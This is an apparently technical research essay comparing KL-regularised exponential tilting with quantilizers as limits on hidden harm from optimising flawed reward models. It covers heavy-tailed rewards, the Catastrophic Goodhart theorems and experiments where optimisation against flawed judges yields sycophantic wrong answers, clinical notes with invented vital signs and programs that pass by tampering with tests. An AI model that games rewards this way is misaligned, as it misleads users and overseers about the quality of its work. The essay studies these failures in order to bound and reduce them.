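In this case the tilt is identical to the 1/60-quantilizer, provided that the quantilizer splits ties in proportion to base probability. The tilt makes each passing program 60 times as likely, which brings the pass rate to 60%. Each failing program becomes 60 × exp(−5), or 0.40, times as likely. The quantilizer samples from the top 1/60, or 0.0167, of the base probability, ranked by reward. Passing programs account for 0.01, so they are all included. Each becomes 60 times as likely, and together they make up 60% of the output. The remaining 40%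 comes from the failing programs, which are all tied at a reward of 0. Their total base probability is 0.99, so each becomes 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40, times as likely.

The two distributions agree because both methods keep outputs with the same reward in their base proportions and only move probability from failures to passes. As β increases from zero, the tilt matches each quantilizer from q = 1 down towards q = 0.01, which it approaches but never reaches. A quantilizer with q below 0.01 returns only passing programs, in their base proportions, so its largest ratio stays at 100, a tighter bound than 1/q.

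(A quantilizer that broke ties in another way, say alphabetically, would give some failing programs a ratio of 60 and the rest a ratio of zero. It would have the same bound and the same pass rate, but it would no longer match the tilt.)

For pass-or-fail rewards, everything Taylor proved about quantilizers also holds for the tilt, including the optimality theorem. Developers who train against a pass-or-fail checker with a KL penalty are therefore training toward a quantilizer, and their value of β determines which one.

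### An evenly spread reward

Most reward models give finer grades. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, assume that rewards under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as many theoretical papers do. They argue that this assumption loses little generality, because a developer can make any reward distribution approximately even by replacing each reward with its rank. This replacement is harmless for methods that use only the ranking, but for a tilt it amounts to choosing a different reward. The even spread is still a convenient example because every quantity has a simple formula.

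Z is (exp(β) − 1)/β, which gives

K = β / (1 − exp(−β)).

For β above about 4, K is nearly equal to β. At β = 10, K is 10.0, while the range limit is exp(10), about 22,000, and the limit from the mean is exp(5), about 148. The top mark gives no limit because a reward of exactly 1 has probability zero. With δ = 0.1, the near-top limit is e/0.1, about 27, which is the tightest of these limits.

A tilt with β = 10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore have the same worst-case guarantee, but the quantilizer has the higher average reward. Its rewards are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, so they average 0.95. The tilt's rewards average 0.90, because 37% of them are below 0.9. To average 0.95, the tilt needs a β of about 20, which makes K about 20 as well. When rewards are evenly spread, the tilt's bound on harm is roughly twice the quantilizer's for the same average reward.

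Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the tilt can never come out ahead in this comparison. For any tilt, take the quantilizer whose q equals the tilt's effective q. The tilt's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, so it is one of the competitors that the theorem covers, and its average reward is at most the quantilizer's. To draw level, the tilt would need the full ratio K on every output above the quantilizer's cut-off and zero on every output below it. With three or more different rewards that is impossible, because the tilt gives middling outputs a ratio below K and the worst outputs a ratio above zero. The two averages are equal only if the base distribution has no more than two reward levels. (A comparison at equal KL divergence favours the tilt instead.)

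The difference carries over to Taylor's guarantee for a reward that may be too generous. If the overestimate averages k under the base distribution, the guaranteed value is the average reward minus K · k. When k is 0.02, the best quantilizer has q = 0.2, an average reward of 0.90 and a guaranteed value of 0.80. The best tilt has β of about 7 and a guaranteed value of 0.72. Leaving the model alone guarantees 0.48, so the tilt provides about three quarters of the possible improvement.

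A developer who knows only the range of the rewards has to give up much more reward to be sure that K ≤ 10. They have to keep exp(β) at or below 10, so β can be at most 2.3. If the rewards are evenly spread, that tilt has an average reward of only 0.68. Its true K is 2.6, just over a quarter of the permitted ratio.

Khalaf and colleagues consider the exact tilt impossible to sample from in practice, because choosing even one token correctly would require adding up the weights of every possible continuation. They propose best-of-Poisson instead, which draws a random number of outputs, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the one with the highest reward. At equal average reward, they find that its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the tilt's. Their formula for its density gives a largest density ratio of μ + 1. Matching the tilt's average reward at β = 10 takes a μ of about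 8.9, so the largest ratio is about 9.9, slightly below the tilt's. For evenly spread rewards, a practical method can therefore replace the tilt without weakening the worst-case guarantee. A quantilizer with the same average reward would have a ratio of only 5.

### Shifting and stretching the reward

A quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards, so the same outputs make up the top tenth if a developer cubes the rewards, takes their logarithms or replaces them with ranks. The 1/q bound therefore holds whatever the reward's units or range.

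Adding a constant to every reward is the only order-preserving change that never affects the tilt. If every reward rises by a, every weight exp(β r) and Z grow by the same factor exp(βa), so the density ratios stay the same. Multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so only the product βR is meaningful, which is why it appears in the range limit.

Changing the reward can also change the guarantee. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question in a left-leaning way with probability 0.9 and in a neutral way with probability 0.1. The user values the first answer at 1 and the second at 2. With β = 1, the tilt raises the probability of a neutral answer only to 0.23. Replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69. The paper presents this as a better-designed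 reward, which it is for this user. But the new rewards are three times the old ones minus three, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect the tilt, so the change is equivalent to keeping the user's own values and setting β to 3. The largest density ratio rises from 2.3 to 6.9, and the range limit rises from 2.7 to 20.

Wang and colleagues hold the designed reward between 0 and a ceiling B, and prove that the KL divergence from the base model then grows at most in proportion to βB. They treat B as the setting that controls how far the model can move. The same ceiling bounds the density ratio, with K ≤ exp(βB), so it also limits hidden harm, but this bound grows exponentially in βB while the KL bound grows linearly.

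Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilt, so a bound should use the *range* of the rewards, R, and not their absolute size. If all the rewards on a prompt lie between 100 and 101, the largest reward is 101 but R is 1, so the tilt at β = 1 can multiply expected harm by at most e. The exponential mechanism's theorem can give a loose bound for a similar reason. Jinshuo compares the scores x + y and 100x + y, where the dataset x and the output y are each 0 or 1. The term in x is the same for both outputs, so it cancels, and both scores give the same output probabilities whatever the data. But the theorem's factor is exp(2ε) for the first score and exp(200ε) for the second.

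R also has to be the range for a *whole* output. When a system gives a reward at every step, capping each step's reward does not cap the total if the number of steps can grow. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a minimal example. At each step an agent chooses between two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The episode ends at a random moment. The regularised optimum chooses the rewarded action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)), which is 0.73 at β = 1. A run of N rewarded actions is therefore 1.46^N times as likely as under the reference policy, or about 45 times for ten steps and 3 × 10¹⁶ times for a hundred. This ratio has no upper bound, even though no single reward exceeds 1. With a fixed number of steps H, the range of the total is at most H, and the range limit is exp(βH), which is finite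 but quickly becomes too large to be useful as H grows.

### The same β on different prompts

A language model has a separate base distribution for every prompt, so K varies from prompt to prompt. It depends on how widely a prompt's rewards are spread, but not on their average. *PoEM* notes that a reward term that depends only on the prompt leaves the KL divergence unchanged, and it leaves the density ratios unchanged for the same reason. To see the effect of spread, suppose β = 10 and each prompt's rewards are spread evenly over a width that depends on the prompt. A factual question whose answers from the model are all about equally good might have a width of 0.1, which gives a K of 1.6. A width of 1 gives a K of 10, and a request for a long essay, with a width of 3, gives a K of 30.

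K can vary just as much when every prompt has the same reward range. The next table uses a pass-or-fail reward and β = 5, so the range limit is always 148.

| Pass rate under the base distribution | Pass rate under the tilt | Effective q | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 94% | 0.11 | 9.4 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.017 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.0077 | 129 |

The guarantee is weakest on the hardest prompts. Passes are rare on these prompts, so the tilt greatly increases the probability of anything that earns one. If a program can pass by tampering with the tests, the tilt makes tampering 129 times as likely on a prompt from the last row but only twice as likely on one from the first.

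A low average K across prompts does not rule out a large increase in total harm. Suppose 99 prompts in every 100 are like the first row and one is like the last. The average K is about 3.3, but if all of the base model's harm occurs on the hard prompt, total harm can still grow 129-fold. Unless we know where the harm occurs, the only safe bound for the whole system is the largest K on any prompt.

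Several papers therefore analyse each prompt separately. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) defines a coverage constant for each prompt, which measures how well the base distribution covers the outputs that the tilt makes more likely. *PoEM* bounds the KL divergence on each prompt using that prompt's own range. A developer could also choose a separate β for each prompt, since K rises steadily with β and the β that gives a target K is easy to find. Dong and colleagues, working on robot control, similarly conclude that no fixed β suits both reliable and unreliable scores, because a large β turns small errors in the score into large errors in behaviour, while a small β makes too little use of a good score.

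A quantilizer needs no such adjustment. With q = 0.1, it raises the expected harm on any prompt at most tenfold, however widely that prompt's rewards vary.

### A q chosen in advance and a q that has to be estimated

A quantilizer's bound follows from q, which the developer picks before looking at any rewards. With a tilt, the developer picks β and then has to find out which q it amounts to. Part of that task is estimating Z. Computing Z exactly would mean summing over all possible texts, but Z is an average under the base distribution, so a developer can estimate it by sampling from the base model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this approach to estimate the tilt's reward gain and KL divergence before any training. Wang and colleagues similarly use samples from the base model to find a suitable reward threshold for each prompt.

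If the reward has a known ceiling, the effective q can be estimated in the same way, and the estimate is stable because it averages factors between 0 and 1. In the pass-or-fail example, 1,000 draws give the effective q of 0.0167 with a standard error of about 0.003, and 10,000 draws reduce the error to 0.001. The number of draws has to be well above 1/q, so checking a tilt's guarantee on a prompt takes more sampling than drawing one output from the corresponding quantilizer. The resulting bound is safe but may be pessimistic. If a judge could give a 10 but never gives any of the model's outputs more than an 8, using 10 as the maximum at β = 1 overstates K by a factor of e², or 7.4.

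Many reward models have no known ceiling, so the obvious substitute for r_max is the highest reward in the sample, which is never above the true maximum but is often below it. A sample of 100 outputs from the toy list misses E 37% of the time. A developer with a sample without E would take 3 as the maximum and, if the other outputs appeared in their usual proportions, would estimate K at 4.4 for β = 1. The true value is 10.8. If E's reward were 8 instead of 4, the estimate would still be 4.4, but the true K would be 87. Each further point on the unseen maximum can multiply K by up to exp(β), and the factor stays close to exp(β) while the output with that reward is too rare to add much to Z.

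Developers also have to estimate the cut-off for a quantilizer built from samples, but errors there are much less serious. If a cut-off meant to mark the top 1% really marks the top 0.8%, the limit on the density ratio is 125 instead of 100. Rewards above the cut-off don't affect this limit, however high they are. With the tilt, the guarantee can depend entirely on the reward of the single best output, even if that output is so rare that no sample of practical size would contain it.

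## Outliers and unbounded rewards

A single overrated output can make the tilt's bound useless. Suppose ordinary rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 5, so that K is about 5. Now add one harmful output that has a base probability of one in a million and a reward that is too high. (Calculations in this section follow from the definitions unless a paper is named.)

| Reward of the harmful output | Probability under the tilt | Density ratio | Probability under a 0.1-quantilizer |
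|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 5 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.00075 | 750 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| 3.44 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 940,000 | 0.00001 |

When the harmful output has a reward of about 3.4, it makes up half of the tilted sampler's outputs. The quantilizer returns it once in 100,000 draws, however high that reward is.

### When one output takes over

Let p be the harmful output's base probability, s its reward, and Z₀ the average of exp(β r) over all the other outputs. Before normalisation, the tilt gives the harmful output a weight of p · exp(βs) and the others a total weight of (1 − p) · Z₀. The harmful output therefore gets at least half of the probability when

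s ≥ (1/β) · log Z₀ + (1/β) · log((1 − p)/p).

The first term, 0.68 in the example, is a kind of average of the ordinary rewards that gives extra weight to the high ones. The second term, 2.76 in the example, is the extra reward the output needs to make up for being rare.

This extra reward grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. At β = 5, an output that is ten times rarer needs just 0.46 more reward, so a one-in-a-billion output takes over at a reward of 4.8. A stronger tilt lowers the threshold. At β = 10, the one-in-a-million output takes over at a reward of 2.15. The change is also abrupt, since at β = 5 the output's share goes from 1% to 99% as its reward rises by 1.8.

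*SAGE* (2026) proves a bound in the other direction for rewards between 0 and R where only a fraction p of outputs earn more than 0. The total variation distance between the tilt and the base distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is at most (exp(βR) − 1) · p. If p is one in a million and R = 1, the bound is 0.00015 at β = 5 and 0.022 at β = 10. At about β = 13.8 it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer rules anything out. This is also the β at which the rewarded outputs could start to make up most of the tilt's samples.

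*SAGE* is about rare successes, such as correct solutions to long reasoning problems, which a weak tilt hardly makes more common. The same arithmetic applies to rare errors, so a β low enough to keep one-in-a-million mistakes rare will also leave one-in-a-million successes rare.

### A judge with rare errors

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with one good output and many bad ones. The bad outputs have a total base probability of ε, and the judge mistakenly scores each of them γ higher than the good output. They take over when

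β ≥ (1/γ) · log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is the condition above with the ordinary reward set to zero. The judge looks accurate on samples from the base distribution, because its average error is proportional to ε.

Correcting most of the reward errors may not help much. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs with ε = 0.01, γ = 1 and β = 10. The tilted sampler produces a bad output 99.6% of the time. If developers find 99 of them and correct their rewards, the last one still has a 69% probability under the paper's formula. A 0.1-quantilizer would return that output at most once in 1,000 draws on average.

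Their trivia experiment with the mistaken user shows a takeover in a real model. They used 58 questions with verified answers and supplied the model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with a fact supporting the right answer. The judge gave +1 for agreeing with the user and 0 for a polite correction. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under the tilt for two judges of different sizes. The last row is what the formula predicts if every wrong answer has the same base probability and the judge scores each one 0.75 above the right answer. (The value 0.75 was chosen to fit the larger judge.)

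| | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger judge | 3.1 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 37.7 | 89.5 |
| Smaller judge | 3.1 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 45.0 | 92.0 |
| Formula with γ = 0.75 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 39.0 | 92.8 |

The formula fits well and predicts the takeover at a β of about 4.6. The multiplier on wrong answers rises from 2 at β = 1 to 29 at β = 8, close to the maximum of 32 it would reach if every answer were wrong.

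The paper's proposed remedy, *envelope sampling*, is to choose more carefully which outputs to check. For each output, the method finds the highest probability that a tilt towards any reward close to the judge's would give that output. It then draws outputs for labelling in proportion to those probabilities. At β = 4, the error was still 33.5% with 256 labelled outputs from the base model, but 2.1% with 256 from the envelope. Labelling every right and wrong answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

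The clinical-note experiment used ordinary training instead of an exact tilt. Qwen3-4B wrote the notes and Qwen3-8B judged them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the eight notes, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, revised the rubric. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of notes ranked by the revised judge. The original judge had given full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other measurements, although the doctor in the transcript said only that the vital signs looked completely normal.

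With labelled notes from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.5% after 32 training updates to 15.1% after 64 and 19.8% after 128. With eight envelope notes, the share was 1.0% after 128 updates. GPT-5.6 Terra rated quality at 0.651 before training, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to 0.563 with the base-model notes and was 0.658 with the envelope notes.

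These percentages are imprecise. The 95% interval around 19.8% runs from 4.7% to 42.2%, and the 1.6% rate before training is one note out of 64. An earlier run with older models scored 1,600 notes per condition, though it trained each model only once. In that run, the share rose from 0.81% to 22.1% when the judge was not revised, a 27-fold increase. An exact 0.1-quantilizer using the same judge could not have exceeded 8.1%.

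The envelope's weighting may matter less than labelling the kinds of outputs that optimisation produces. In the newer experiment, the researchers also labelled notes from a model already trained against the flawed judge. With this approach, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for the base model. But the envelope did better in simulations where the judge overrated some bad outputs much more than others.

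The results of these experiments did not depend on unbounded rewards, since the clinical judge's scores lay between 0 and 1. A bounded range prevents outliers from dominating the tilted distribution only if β is small enough for that range.

### Rewards with no maximum

Many reward models can return any real number. If rewards under the base distribution have no upper limit, the density ratio exp(β r)/Z has no upper limit either, so no finite K bounds it. The damage then depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Among sets of outputs with the same base probability, the tilt most increases the probability of the set with the highest rewards. We can therefore measure the worst case by calculating the probability of the top one-in-a-million outputs after tilting.

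If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then Z = exp(βm + β²σ²/2), which is finite for every β. The tilted rewards are also normal, with the same standard deviation and a mean that is βσ² higher. When βσ = 2, the mean rises by two standard deviations. The top one-in-a-million outputs begin 4.75 standard deviations above the old mean but only 2.75 above the new one, so their probability rises by a factor of 2,950, to about 0.003. For the top one-in-a-billion outputs, the factor is about 32,000, and it keeps growing for rarer outputs.

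If we know an event's base probability, we can still bound its probability under the tilt. But no single multiplier bounds the increase in every expected cost. The tilt's KL divergence is only 2 nats, and a finite KL or chi-squared divergence still gives weaker guarantees. A quantilizer with the same average reward has a q of about 0.058, so it can multiply any expected cost by at most about 17.

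Exponentially distributed rewards have a thicker tail. If the chance of a reward above t is exp(−t), then Z = 1/(1 − β) for β below 1, and the tilt raises the probability of the top fraction p of outcomes to p^(1−β). At β = 0.5, the top millionth of outcomes gets a probability of one in a thousand, even though the KL divergence is only 0.31 nats. At β = 0.9, it gets a probability of about one in four. At β = 1 and above, Z is infinite, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

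For heavy-tailed rewards, the tilted distribution doesn't exist at any positive β. Outputs with rewards above t contribute at least exp(βt) times their total probability to Z. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that probability falls more slowly than any exponential, so this lower bound grows without limit as t rises, and Z is infinite. Dividing by Z therefore doesn't give a probability distribution.

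The training objective has no maximum in this case. If every reward is capped at t, a tilt exists again, and its objective value is (log Z_t)/β, where Z_t is the normalising constant for the capped rewards. Evaluating the same tilt with the true rewards cannot lower that value. Since Z_t grows without limit as t rises, so does the objective. This is why the proof that the tilt is optimal requires Z to be finite. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) states that assumption explicitly, while *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes instead that the reward has an upper limit.

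The table compares each tilt with the quantilizer that has the same average reward.

| Rewards under the base distribution | Strength of tilt | Largest density ratio | Worst one-in-a-million event under the tilt, per million outputs | Same event under the quantilizer, per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | β = 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Normal | βσ = 2 | Unlimited | 2,950 | 17 |
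| Exponential, rate 1 | β = 0.5 | Unlimited | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed | Any β > 0 | No tilt exists | – | – |

A quantilizer still exists in the heavy-tailed case, for any choice of q.

To meet the takeover condition, an output with base probability p needs an extra reward of about log(1/p)/β. Whether rare outputs meet it depends on how fast rewards rise as outputs get rarer. Under a normal distribution, rewards rise more slowly than log(1/p), so sufficiently rare outputs never take over. Under an exponential distribution, they rise in proportion to log(1/p), so β determines whether rare outputs take over. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, they eventually outgrow any multiple of log(1/p), so some outputs are extreme enough to take over however small β is.

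### Real output spaces are finite

One reply is that a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs. Some output therefore has the highest reward, so the tilted distribution exists for every β and K is finite.

The reply is correct, but K can then approach 1 divided by that text's base probability, or about 10⁶⁰ for the earlier example of a 200-token text. If the other rewards are evenly spread and β = 5, such a text needs a reward of about 28 to get half of the tilted distribution's probability, which makes K half of that limit.

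If the rewards resemble a heavy-tailed distribution all the way up to the top-scoring text, that text can take over at a tiny β. Suppose the rewards look lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a standard normal distribution. An output at the one-in-a-million level then has a reward of about 116 and takes over at β = 0.12. At the one-in-10¹² level, the reward is about 1,140 and the takeover happens at β = 0.024. At the one-in-10⁶⁰ level, the reward is about 13 million and the takeover happens at β = 0.00001. The tilted distribution exists in this finite case, but at any ordinary β, a developer would get almost only the most extreme outputs.

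*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and his co-authors split the reward r into true utility V and an error X, so that r = V + X, and ask when optimising r improves V. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In the catastrophic version, the reward grows without limit while utility ends up no better than the base model's.

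| Theorem | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy-tailed rewards with a finite mean | Some distribution combines an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence |
| 2 | Light-tailed rewards | A limit on KL divergence limits the average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does |
| 3 | As in 1, for a model whose reward depends only on the finished text | A language model can produce the distribution in Theorem 1 |
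| 4 | V and X light-tailed and independent, V without an upper limit | The tilt's expected utility grows without limit as β increases |
| 5 | V and X independent, X heavy-tailed, V with a much lighter tail | Keeping only outputs above an ever higher reward brings expected utility back to the base average |
| 6 | V and X independent, X with a tail lighter than any exponential, V without an upper limit | Keeping only outputs above an ever higher reward raises expected utility without limit |

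The proof of Theorem 1 takes the outputs with rewards above a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Each has a reward of at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. For example, if the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, one output in 10¹⁸ has a reward above a million. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds about 15 to the average reward, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed rewards, the same divergence allows the average to rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

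In this example, the density ratio of the extreme outputs is 10¹³. The new policy behaves like the base model almost all the time, but once in 100,000 outputs it behaves like an extremely selective quantilizer. A limit on the density ratio rules this policy out. With a limit of 10, rewards above a million occur less than once in 10¹⁷ outputs.

Theorems 1 and 3 show that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but not that training would find one. They also don't describe the exponential tilt, which doesn't exist for heavy-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on the training process. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which might let utility grow too. They expect a catastrophe when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, but they support this only with an informal argument about a toy model.

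They did produce such a failure in training. They took EleutherAI's Pythia 1B, treated a reward model's score as the true utility, and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Partway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later its text was mostly "the", and the reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

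How far the outlier examples apply to real training depends partly on whether reward rises gradually. A training run can reinforce only the outputs it samples, so it will never reach an isolated text with a base probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. But it can reach an equally improbable text in small steps if each step earns a little more reward, as each extra "the" did here.

### Losing the bound and losing utility

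Theorem 4 shows that a tilt with no density-ratio bound can still do a lot of good. The reason is easiest to see by writing the tilt's weight as

exp(β(V + X)) = exp(βV) · exp(βX).

If V and X are independent under the base distribution, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The tilt therefore favours high utility exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. If V is normal with standard deviation 2, for instance, its average rises by 4β. (For the theorem to hold at every β, Z must also stay finite, so exponential tails are too thick even though they count as light.)

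Theorem 5 describes a different failure, which occurs when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Keeping only outputs above a reward threshold is quantilization, with q equal to the base probability of passing the threshold. The 1/q bound still holds as q approaches zero, but expected utility returns to the base model's average, because an extremely high reward usually comes from one very large error in the reward for an output of ordinary quality.

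An example shows both results. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one output in a thousand, chosen without regard to V, has a reward that is 100 too high. The tilt's average utility equals β, and at β = 2.4 practically all of its outputs are overrated. A 0.01-quantilizer also has an average utility of 2.4, but only 10% of its outputs are overrated. A 0.001-quantilizer returns only overrated outputs, and its average utility is 0, the same as with no selection, although its bound would allow harm to grow a thousandfold.

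The tilt does well here only because the overrated outputs are no more harmful than the rest. If they also did serious harm, the tilt would cause that harm almost every time. V and X would then no longer be independent, so Theorem 4 wouldn't apply.

In practice, errors and quality are often related, as with the clinical notes, where the same invention raised the score and made the note worse. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and that weaker assumptions that look sufficient often are not. In their counterexample, V is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero for every V, and its tails are light. But nearly all very high rewards come from outputs with V between −1 and 1, so expected utility cannot grow without limit as the reward threshold rises. They give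 its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because an output at the top of that range needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold.

Theorem 5 concerns the limit of extreme selection, so moderate quantilization may still be useful. In a simulation of best-of-N, Kwa and colleagues drew utilities and errors from several distributions and increased N from 1 to 65,536. With normal errors, utility rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose at first and usually began to fall when N was between 100 and 1,000. The Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, was the only error distribution for which selection never helped noticeably.

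### Evidence on the tails of reward models

Whether these theorems matter for current systems depends on how real rewards are distributed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a much less realistic base distribution than Llama's text.

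A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about outputs rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an automated attack that changes tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence it found had a reward of about 2.2, while Llama's ordinary texts averaged 0.3. The sequence's base probability was around exp(−1,340), so by the takeover condition it would dominate the tilt only at a β above 700. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out worse ones.

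Light-tailed rewards suggest that the errors are also light-tailed but don't prove it, because heavy tails in V and X could in principle cancel out. The results are also from 2024 and cover only two fairly small models.

More recent papers don't settle how common heavy tails are in reward-model scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cite Kwa and colleagues as evidence of heavy tails, although that study found mostly light ones. Their experiments use rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed and attacks on the reward through particular tokens, so they show what heavy tails would do but not how often they occur.

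In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for learning from human preferences, and found that the shape of the upper tail varied widely from prompt to prompt. But they scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, which is almost the opposite of the usual meaning. A heavy tail in their sense makes a tilt safer, because K is small when high rewards are common.

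Hsu and colleagues' measurements help to estimate K for bounded rewards. They model the chance that a response's reward falls within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ), where κ is larger when more responses score near the top. If that formula held over the whole range, K at β = 10 would be about 1.3 for κ = 10, 10 for κ = 1, and 5,100 for κ = 0.1. They set the midpoint of their method at the median estimate of κ, and used 0.1 for AlpacaFarm. A tilt with β = 10 could therefore have a very weak guarantee on a typical AlpacaFarm prompt, even though the rewards are bounded. The formula is an approximation fitted only to the highest-scoring responses, so 5,100 is a rough estimate.

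## Weaker guarantees from average divergences

Even when a rare output's density ratio is enormous, an average taken over all the ratios can be small, and a small average still limits harm. But to use such a limit, a developer has to know more about the harm than its average under the base distribution. KL divergence, which averages log w, gives the loosest limits. Averages of higher powers of w give tighter ones, and as the power grows they approach the density-ratio bound. (Figures in this section without a named source follow from the definitions.)

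### What KL divergence limits

Take any set of bad outputs, and call getting one of them "the event". Let its probability be p under the base distribution and P under a new distribution μ. For a given P, the KL divergence is lowest when μ multiplies the probability of every output in the event by P/p and that of every other output by (1 − P)/(1 − p). Hence, for any μ,

KL(μ ‖ π0) ≥ P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

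The limit is the largest P that satisfies this condition. If the KL divergence is 2 nats, an event with a base probability of one in a million can have a probability of up to 0.18. KL divergence alone can't give a tighter limit, because the two-level distribution just described reaches this one.

A slightly looser version is easier to read:

P ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p).

The limit falls only logarithmically as the event becomes rarer. At a divergence of 2 nats, making the event a thousand times rarer lowers the exact limit from 0.18 to 0.11.

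For costs that vary in size, the identity that proved the tilt optimal gives a bound if we put the cost in place of the reward. For every λ > 0,

E_μ[c] ≤ ( KL(μ ‖ π0) + log E_π0[exp(λc)] ) / λ.

This bound needs the base distribution's average of exp(λc) to be finite for some λ. If the cost is heavy-tailed, as financial losses may be, the average is infinite and the bound doesn't apply. No other argument from KL divergence can replace it, because Kwa and colleagues' first theorem, which shows that average reward can be high at a tiny KL divergence, applies equally to a heavy-tailed cost.

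### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

The *chi-squared divergence* averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(μ ‖ π0) = E_π0[(w − 1)²] = E_π0[w²] − 1.

Since E_μ[c] equals E_π0[w · c], the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_μ[c] ≤ √( E_π0[w²] · E_π0[c²] ).

If the harm is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, then P ≤ √((1 + χ²) · p), where p is the event's probability under the base distribution and P is its probability under the sampler. For the same χ², an event that is 100 times rarer under the base distribution has a bound only ten times lower.

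A chi-squared limit can rule out policies that a KL limit allows. In the earlier example of that theorem, the policy's KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is at least 100 million.

Hölder's inequality extends Cauchy–Schwarz to any power a above 1. For an event it gives

P ≤ (E_π0[w^a])^(1/a) · p^(1 − 1/a).

The *Rényi divergence* of order a expresses the same average on a logarithmic scale:

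D_a = log(E_π0[w^a]) / (a − 1).

As a approaches 1, D_a approaches the KL divergence, and at a = 2 it is log(1 + χ²). As a grows without limit, D_a approaches log K, where K is the largest density ratio, and the limit on P approaches K · p. (As a approaches 1, Hölder's limit rises to 1 and becomes useless, which is why KL divergence needs the separate argument above.)

For the exponential tilt, w is exp(β r)/Z(β), where Z(β) is the normalising constant at inverse temperature β. Raising w to the power a and averaging gives

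E_π0[w^a] = Z(aβ) / Z(β)^a.

This average is finite exactly when Z(aβ) is. A tilt therefore has a finite chi-squared divergence only if a tilt twice as strong also exists.

The earlier tilt of exponentially distributed rewards at β = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.31 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is infinite because no tilt exists at 2β = 1. Rényi divergences of order below 2 are finite and still give bounds. The tilted sampler produces one of the top one-in-a-million outputs with probability 0.001. KL divergence alone gives an upper bound of 0.033 on this probability, and the best order, about 1.9, gives 0.0035.

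### One rare event at 2 nats

The next table again uses normally distributed rewards with βσ = 2. This tilt has a KL divergence of 2 nats, and E_π0[w²] is e⁴, or about 54.6. The table gives the highest probability of a rare event that is consistent with each kind of information.

| What the developer knows | One-in-a-million event | One-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|
| The KL divergence is 2 nats | 0.18 | 0.11 |
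| The tilt's chi-squared divergence | 0.0074 | 0.00023 |
| All of the tilt's Rényi divergences | 0.0050 | 0.000053 |
| The sampler is a quantilizer with a KL divergence of 2 nats | 0.0000074 | 0.0000000074 |

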